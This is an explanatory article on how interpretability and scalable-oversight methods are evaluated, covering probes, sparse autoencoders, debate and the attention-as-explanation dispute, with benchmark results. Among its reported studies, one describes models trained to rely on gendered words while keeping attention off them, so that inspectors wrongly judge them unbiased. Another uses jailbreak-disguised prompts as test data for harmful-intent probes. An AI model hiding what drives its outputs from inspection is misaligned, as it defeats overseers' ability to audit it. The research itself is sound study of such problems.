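# Disputing the evaluation metric as a reply to negative interpretability results

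## What does it mean to say that a method was scored on the wrong metric?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it produces an output. Developers train a language model on large amounts of data rather than programming its behaviour by hand, and in training the model acquires strategies spread across the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". A related field, scalable oversight, looks for ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

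Many methods in both fields do badly when researchers test them. Defenders of a method often reply that the test measured the wrong thing, so a poor score is weak evidence about whether the method does what it is meant to do. They are sometimes right, but they could say the same after any failure, so the reply needs to be checked case by case.

### The methods in dispute

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes along the way are its activations. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that a particular combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet becomes active when the model processes a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge.

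A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property of the input. One of the 113 tasks compiled in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is to predict whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. Researchers run the model on many headlines and record the activation vector x at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of each. They fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for front-page headlines and low for the rest. If the probe works on headlines left out of its training data, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does not show whether the model uses that information.

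Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector h, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original. Training minimises

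‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the distance between what went in and what came out. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much the penalty weighs. Each entry of h is a latent, active or inactive on a given input. Researchers hope that a latent will match a single concept, and some do look that way: Anthropic reported one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

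In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. The newsletter article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered Austin. When they replaced the internal features for "Texas" with those for "California", it answered Sacramento. This is evidence that the model was using the Texas features to reach its answer, which a probe's accuracy alone could not have established. Interventions can also change more than intended. One test that Karvonen and colleagues adopted measures whether an edit can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

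Debate is an oversight method that does not examine the model's internals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough about travel to assess the point at which the exchange stops. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question to test by experiment in each setting. In current experiments, such as those of Carro,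 Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judge may be a person or a weaker language model.

### Metrics, target claims and baselines

A metric is the quantity a test uses to score a method. The target claim is what the method should achieve or show. For a sparse autoencoder, an ambitious target claim would be that its latents correspond to the concepts the language model actually uses. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of those concepts to check the latents against. Researchers therefore use a proxy metric, something they can measure in place of the target, which is usually reconstruction loss.

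A method can score well on a proxy metric without achieving the goal the proxy stands for. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and exactly one active latent per input, which could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would be a lookup table with a separate entry for each activation vector, and a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the model represents anything.

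To say that a method was scored on the wrong metric is to question the metric's construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a metric measures what it is said to measure. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows how a perfect score can hide a lack of it. Suppose two probes are meant to measure how a restaurant review rates the service. Let T be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. The first probe's score is T. The second's is T + 0.5N, so it gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to reviews that complain about it. Both probes rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, so both get a perfect AUROC, a standard accuracy metric equal to the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. They get the same AUROC even though the second probe's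 score also depends on whether the reviewer liked the food.

The problem also occurs in practice. Klein trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B activations, using reviews in which opinions of food and service usually agreed. For probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best one, editing only the food opinion shifted the average "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Retraining on reviews without that correlation removed much of the effect.

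Most scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, a simpler method run on the same test. If a classifier built on SAE latents detects harmful requests well but an ordinary linear probe detects them better, the classifier's score doesn't show that the autoencoder helped. The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one of the two answers. Kenton and colleagues compared the two protocols across a range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). If judges do as well with one consultant as with two debaters, adding an opponent hasn't helped them.

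A result is negative when a method scores lower than its supporters expected or fails to beat the baseline.

### The reply as an argument

Write E for the metric in the test and G for the target claim. The defender's reply has this form:

- The method failed on E.
- E does not track G.
- So the failure is weak evidence against G.

The objection depends mostly on the claim about tracking. We can reasonably say that E tracks G if methods that achieve G are more likely to do well on E than methods that do not. Even if this link is weak, doing badly on E is some evidence that a method does not achieve G.

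The mismatch between E and G can also run in only one direction. The restaurant probe and the unlimited dictionary both score perfectly on E without achieving G, which shows that success on E is poor evidence for G. This does not, by itself, excuse a method that scored badly. Someone defending that method needs a case where a method achieves G and still scores badly on E. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a sparse autoencoder. If so, poor reconstruction counts against an autoencoder even though good reconstruction proves little.

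A reader's comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their findings, at least has the form that an objection to the metric needs. The commenter imagines an ideal autoencoder with zero reconstruction error, in which every latent exactly matches one of the model's own features, and doubts that even this autoencoder would do well in a probing comparison. If the commenter is right, losing such a comparison is only weak evidence that an autoencoder falls short of the ideal.

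Even a reply of the right shape can break in three places.

**The metric may track the method's goal after all.** Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders improve our understanding of neural networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. A defender who rejects a particular task has to explain why finding the model's concepts wouldn't help with it. Saying that the method wasn't designed for the task isn't enough, because many tools are useful for tasks they weren't designed for.

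**G may have changed after the failure.** E can fail to track a modest goal but still track the ambitious one that people held before the test. Some researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to give an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation, and others wanted a rough tool for exploring it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, took the modest view in the discussion under a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He quoted his own messages from April 2024 to show that he had held this view before the bad results, and he granted that people with the larger hope probably had "a big update to make". Without a reason like this that is independent of the failure, changing the standard is what people call moving the goalposts.

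**The method may fail on the better metric too.** A successful reply removes evidence against the method but adds none in its favour. A defender who says that another metric would be fairer still has to test the method on it. Kantamneni and colleagues tried some of the uses that earlier work had recommended for sparse autoencoders, such as spotting faulty datasets, and found that simple baselines could match them there as well. A defender who names no other metric is in an even weaker position. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, meaning that some test could in principle prove them wrong. A claim does not meet that requirement if its supporters reject every test after seeing the result.

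### Three current disputes

Developers of sparse autoencoders have mostly judged them by reconstruction loss at a given level of sparsity. Other researchers have used the latents for probing and compared them with ordinary classifiers. Defenders object that probing starts from a concept a person chose, whereas autoencoders are meant to discover concepts nobody thought to look for.

Truth probes are linear probes that classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and they are usually scored by their accuracy on labelled statements. In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy may show only that the information can be decoded, and that intervention is needed to find out which features drive the model's behaviour. Someone who wants the probe only as a detector can reply that interventions test whether a feature affects behaviour,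 which a detector does not require.

Debate has three candidate metrics. Most experiments measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. Michael and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate should remain useful even where it cannot settle a question, provided judges are well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often they are right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery call judge accuracy "the wrong metric" and would instead measure how much better an AI system scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one.

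### Critics change the metric too

Critics of a method dispute metrics too, not only its defenders. The case against sparse autoencoders began when researchers stopped trusting a metric on which the method was doing well. New designs kept improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, but Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy for downstream tasks we care about", where a downstream task is a practical job on which researchers can try the method.

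Smith and colleagues, who had done a lot of work on sparse autoencoders themselves, had reached a similar point. They could not tell how well the method worked because they had no set of true features to compare the latents against. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to serve ambitious purposes, it should already make something new possible, so they looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safety training) that were not in the classifiers' training data. The autoencoders performed worse than linear probes on this task.

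The critics reverse the defenders' reply. They argue that the method succeeded on E, but E does not track G, so the success is weak evidence for G. The unlimited dictionary gets a perfect reconstruction score without providing any insight, so the critics have good reason to distrust reconstruction loss. Their replacement metric needs its own justification, though, and Smith and colleagues later wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an optimal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on the test they had chosen.

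## How did the earlier dispute over attention weights turn out?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a neural network's predictions and found that they mostly do not. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that part of the testing was unsound. They ran four other tests, in which attention did well on some datasets and badly on others. The dispute is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned small text classifiers, which larger language models have mostly displaced. In 2023, one author from each side jointly concluded that attention can explain such classifiers' predictions under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model.

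### Why people read attention as an explanation

Most of the networks in the dispute were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries information along as it goes. For the word at position t, the network computes a vector h_t. An attention mechanism then gives each vector a weight α_t. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum

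h_α = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

where T is the number of words. With one weight per word, researchers could lay the weights over the text as a heatmap and read the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a model that predicts five stars for a film review and puts more weight on "loved" and "good" than on "the" or "movie".

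An LSTM mixes information from other words into each word's vector before the model assigns attention weights. The vector for "movie" might be only 80 per cent "movie", with the rest coming from "the" and "good", so a large weight on that vector would not mean that the word "movie" mattered.

The question mattered in practice to people on both sides. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk looking back on the dispute, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recalled that Jain had wanted to help curators find the relevant parts of medical documents. Wiegreffe had worked on assigning diagnostic codes to hospital notes.

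### What Jain and Wallace found

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention shows why a model made its prediction. They reasoned that if it does, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a different set of weights should lead to a different prediction. Seven of their ten datasets were for two-way classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital notes. Two were for question answering, and one involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

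They compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings of the words match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the LSTM, attention's average correlation across the datasets and their classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out.

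Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the many unimportant words in a text could add noise and lower these figures. But noise alone would not explain why the same metric gave correlations of 0.48 to 0.84 between attention and gradients for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Nor would it explain why gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention.

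They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69. For many texts, they found weights close to that maximum.

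In one negative film review, the network's own attention highlighted the word "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the network still gave the review a strongly negative score of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, and that a heatmap highlighting "waste" was therefore misleading.

Hospital notes from diabetes patients were an exception. A few words in these notes are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

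### The objection to the alternative weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first criticised the work in a blog post that also questioned the correlation metric. In their later paper, they found the correlation results convincing and objected to the alternative weights.

Part of the objection is about how much freedom the search had. In a task with two classes, the prediction depends on the attention weights only through the weighted average α₁s₁ + … + α_T s_T, where s_t is the score the output layer would give to word t's vector on its own. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only this average.

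Suppose a review contains "brilliant" and "moving", and their vectors have the same score. Shifting all the attention weight from "brilliant" to "moving" leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the trained network relied on "brilliant". A defender of attention needs a case like this, where the weights reflect what the network used but still fail the test.

The search also chose new weights for each text separately. A real network computes its weights for every text with the same learned parameters, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the weights they found. They had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs either, so readers could not tell how unusual the alternatives were.

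Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second explanation does not make the first one false. Jain replied, in a blog post that Jain and Wiegreffe summarise, that several valid causes can exist, but a heatmap should still show which one the model used. That is a good answer if the goal is to find out how the model reached its prediction, but it does not fix the problem with the search, because weights that the researchers inserted by hand are not evidence of what the model used either.

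### The replacement tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on LSTMs, using six of the original two-way classification datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the network to give every word the same weight. If it does just as well that way, its learned attention cannot explain much. Uniform weights lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on telling acute from chronic anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. On two news datasets the drop was less than 0.01, and they excluded both from the later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". By doing so they removed some of Jain and Wallace's counter-examples, but also conceded that attention explains little on those datasets. The drop was just as small on SST, a set of single sentences labelled by sentiment, which they kept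 as a borderline case.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely on notes from patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes look less remarkable.

The same result can count against attention, because a heatmap that changes when someone retrains the network is a poor guide to why the network makes its predictions. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reported extreme instability on the same diabetes dataset and warned that interpreting models through attention could be misleading.

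**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** They put the LSTM's learned attention weights into a model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives the simpler model's F1 with four sets of weights. The last column uses weights from the adversarially trained networks described below.

| Dataset | Uniform weights | Weights the simple model learned | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
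|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, although the margin on SST was small. This is good evidence that the attention weights captured something about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about how the LSTM reached its predictions, because a word can be informative without the LSTM relying on it.

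**Adversarially trained models.** To answer Jain and Wallace's question without setting weights by hand, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to copy the first network's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the new network and b the original. TVD measures how far their predictions differ, KL measures how far their attention differs, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. A single network now had to produce the alternative weights for every text.

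Such networks turned out to exist. On IMDb, one reached an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, with an average divergence in attention of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On SST, training could move attention almost any distance from the original without harming the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their results supported the view that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated the effect.

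The adversaries' weights mostly did badly in the simple model, as the last column of the table shows. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that these weights were worse explanations than the originals. But the IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the original network did, even though its weights were poor guides to which words were informative. Its LSTM had probably mixed the useful information into the vectors of other words, which is the problem Jain and Wallace had suspected. The exception was Anaemia, where the adversary's weights were as useful as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought this was partly because that adversary had stayed closer to the original attention.

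The reply did more than complain about the metric, because attention could fail these tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported that it did fail on some datasets, and wrote that their results should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the one true account of a model's prediction. They also released their code so that other researchers could check attention on their own models.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

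Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the verdict also depends on what "explanation" means. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Their 2020 article describes a hypothetical weather model that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the model really works that way, this explanation is faithful but not plausible, and the model's designers would badly need to know about it.

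Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may trust the prediction for reasons the model did not use. They also warned against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, although no heatmap reflects the model's reasoning.

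Wiegreffe and Pinter said that if the goal is a plausible explanation, the existence of alternative attention weights is no objection. But Jain and Wallace had stated that they were testing faithfulness, so defending attention only as plausible would change the claim in dispute. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested faithfulness, so their defense did not rely on plausibility alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg also identified the assumptions behind each side's tests. Jain and Wallace's search relied on the idea that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries relied more on the idea that two models which make the same predictions reason the same way. This second idea is also doubtful, because an adversary may have learned a different way to reach the same answers, in which case both networks' heatmaps could be faithful. Jacovi and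 Goldberg thought researchers would always find some counterexample to perfect faithfulness, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### How later researchers judged the dispute

Later work found that the answer depended more on the task. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes experiments by Vashishth and colleagues on tasks with one text and tasks with two. With a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention did not explain the model's reasoning. In translation, or in judging whether one sentence follows from another, altering the weights significantly damaged performance, and attention tracked other measures of importance. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found a similar divide when it applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's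 adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference, where the method failed to produce different attention. The original dispute had therefore concentrated on tasks where attention was least likely to work as an explanation.

Other results favoured the critics. Serrano and Smith found that removing the parts of a text ranked highest by attention changed the model's decision less often than removing the parts ranked highest by gradients. They did not need to find alternative weights, so the objection to Jain and Wallace's search does not apply. Pruthi and colleagues trained models that relied on gendered words while keeping attention off them, so that a user checking the heatmap would wrongly conclude that the model was unbiased.

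Neely and colleagues disputed even the correlation test, which both sides had accepted. They compared several established explanation methods, found that the methods agreed only slightly with one another, and concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion. If they are right, Jain and Wallace's low correlations are weaker evidence than both sides had thought.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why a developer would need attention to find out which words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods such as gradients are designed for this and take account of the whole computation, while attention reflects only one step. They allowed that attention might still suit other users and goals, but their argument about the developer's goal is hard to answer because they compare attention with an alternative that is easy to run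 and needs little compute.

The debate "did not conclusively prove or disprove" that attention is interpretable, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). Jain and Wiegreffe said in 2023 that they had "agreed on many things", including that both searches had found alternative attention weights, though with varying success. They also agreed that faithfulness is hard to test without a known correct explanation, so researchers have to persuade others that their criteria are meaningful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

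By then the field had moved to transformers, the networks behind current language models, which compute attention many times over. Jain and Wiegreffe counted about 160,000 attention patterns for a 100-token input to a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, and thought attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions. Researchers still study it to learn how transformers work in general, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that newer studies more often check their interpretations of attention with causal tests.

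## What did the tests of sparse autoencoders find?

In early 2025, three teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly did better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for autoencoders across 113 classification tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were also better at steering a model's output. The results disappointed many researchers because new autoencoder designs had been improving steadily on the metrics that developers used.

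### How developers measured progress

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write an autoencoder's encoder and decoder as

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and h is the vector of latents. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most latents are inactive on any given input. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and the decoder adds them up, weighting each by the strength of its latent.

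In the basic version, training balances the reconstruction loss against the sparsity penalty λ‖h‖₁. Training can lower this penalty by weakening active latents as well as by switching some off, and weakening them makes the reconstruction worse. Later designs avoid this problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly.

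Developers compared designs on three metrics:

- Mean squared error is the average reconstruction loss. Researchers usually divide it by the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that guess.
- L0 is the average number of active latents per input.
- The rise in the model's loss measures how much the language model suffers from the reconstruction. Researchers run the model, replace x with x̂ partway through, and record how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token.

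There were good reasons to use sparsity, mean squared error and the rise in the model's loss as proxies. A person can inspect a few dozen active latents but not thousands, so an interpretable description has to be sparse. It also has to be faithful, because a description that loses much of the activation may leave out what the model was using. Mean squared error treats all errors of the same size alike, even if some destroy information the model needs, and the rise in loss helps make up for this. None of the three requires a list of the model's true concepts.

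The scores could still be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. By one common measure it preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance, where zero per cent is the performance with the activations set to zero. But setting them to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure performance by the computing power needed to match it. Training a model to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction in place would take 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

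The developers knew that they were using proxies. Gao and colleagues wrote that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was not the end goal, and they added a probing metric. They checked how well the best single latent predicted the label in each of 61 classification tasks. The latents beat single entries of the activation vector, but a linear probe, which can combine all the entries, is a much stronger baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues said it was unclear how well their interpretability ratings matched practical usefulness, and called for tests closer to real applications. Five of the seven people who wrote that paper later worked on the DeepMind study.

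### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues expected probes that used sparse autoencoder latents to do better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an autoencoder would have one latent or a small group of latents for each concept. A probe restricted to a few latents would then be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

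The researchers took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also embedded harmful text in innocent tasks, such as asking how many words it contained, so that a probe could not succeed just by spotting alarming words. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on another 1,014 of the same kind. A further 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that the probes had not seen in training.

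All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

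The team had worried that its autoencoders captured too little about conversations, because their training data contained no chat responses. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The restriction to a few latents was only part of the problem. When the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of on x, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but helped the probe generalise. With the further training on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

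Two features of the test favoured the linear probe. The probe's score was so close to perfect that no other method could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The team had also used the autoencoders to help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two original datasets seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed several accidental cues of this kind before the comparison. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have relied on the cues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

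After the study, the team stopped prioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues described the probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited negative results from other researchers on probing, on steering and on removing knowledge from models. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where autoencoders beat a baseline. They kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and moved on to topics such as how deceptive models work internally.

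### The 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested many tasks, because a single one might happen to suit linear probes. These included detecting whether an athlete plays basketball, whether ChatGPT wrote a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. They also used Gemma 2 9B, and got similar results when they repeated most of the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

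To build a probe from an autoencoder, they computed each latent's average strength on the positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most and trained a classifier on those. The baselines were five types of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, and small neural networks.

Most of the comparisons asked whether someone who already had the baselines would gain anything from adding autoencoder probes. Let B be the set of baselines and S the set of autoencoder probes. For any set of methods A, let m(A) be the method with the best AUROC on validation data, which is data set aside for choosing between methods. The gain is

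AUROC_test(m(B ∪ S)) − AUROC_test(m(B))

This is a fairer question than whether some autoencoder probe has the highest test score, because a researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test result will sometimes find a winner by luck. Kantamneni and Engels had made this mistake themselves. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were excited by early wins on noisy datasets, but the wins disappeared when they chose methods by validation score.

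The formula can also put autoencoders at a disadvantage, because each added probe increases the chance that one will score well on the validation data by luck. The overall result did not depend on this, since the baselines also did better when the researchers compared the best probes of each kind directly.

They expected little benefit with plentiful, balanced data, so they also tested four harder conditions.

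| Condition | What they changed | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in average score |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
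| Covariate shift | Test inputs of a different kind from the training inputs, on eight tasks | Often generalised worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single autoencoder probe.

In one covariate-shift task, the best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. Its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have seemed accurate to anyone who checked it only in English.

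The result also depended on how strong the baseline was. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used every token in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then added a baseline probe that also used the whole prompt, learning which tokens to pay attention to, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

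The most encouraging result for autoencoders came from mislabelled data. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the official labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for a quarter of them. On held-out sentences with wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate overall, and researchers could also find the bad labels with logistic regression. Kantamneni and Engels still thought the existing tools for autoencoders made this kind of work easier in practice.

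### Better reconstruction without better probing

If reconstruction at a given sparsity is a good proxy for usefulness, newer designs should make better probes. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than the basic design at a given sparsity, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of a smaller Gemma model. Probing scores rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels noted a similar pattern on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders.

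Reconstruction may still matter for probing. For a given design and dictionary size, autoencoders with more active latents usually reconstruct activations better, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that they also made better probes. Lost information also hurt the DeepMind team's probe on reconstructions when the prompts were unfamiliar. These results suggest that poor reconstruction can harm a probe, but the improvements from newer designs were too small, or of the wrong kind, to help much. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding also complicates the case for sparsity, because the sparser autoencoders, which should be easier to interpret, made worse probes.

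### Steering a model's output

Steering means changing a model's activations so that it produces text about a chosen concept or in a chosen style. Wu and colleagues tested steering on two Gemma 2 models, using sets of 500 concepts. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method that fails badly on any one gets a low score. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected the concepts in text.

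| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA retrains a model with little compute by adding a small number of weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the result to the model's activations. This very simple method beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks.

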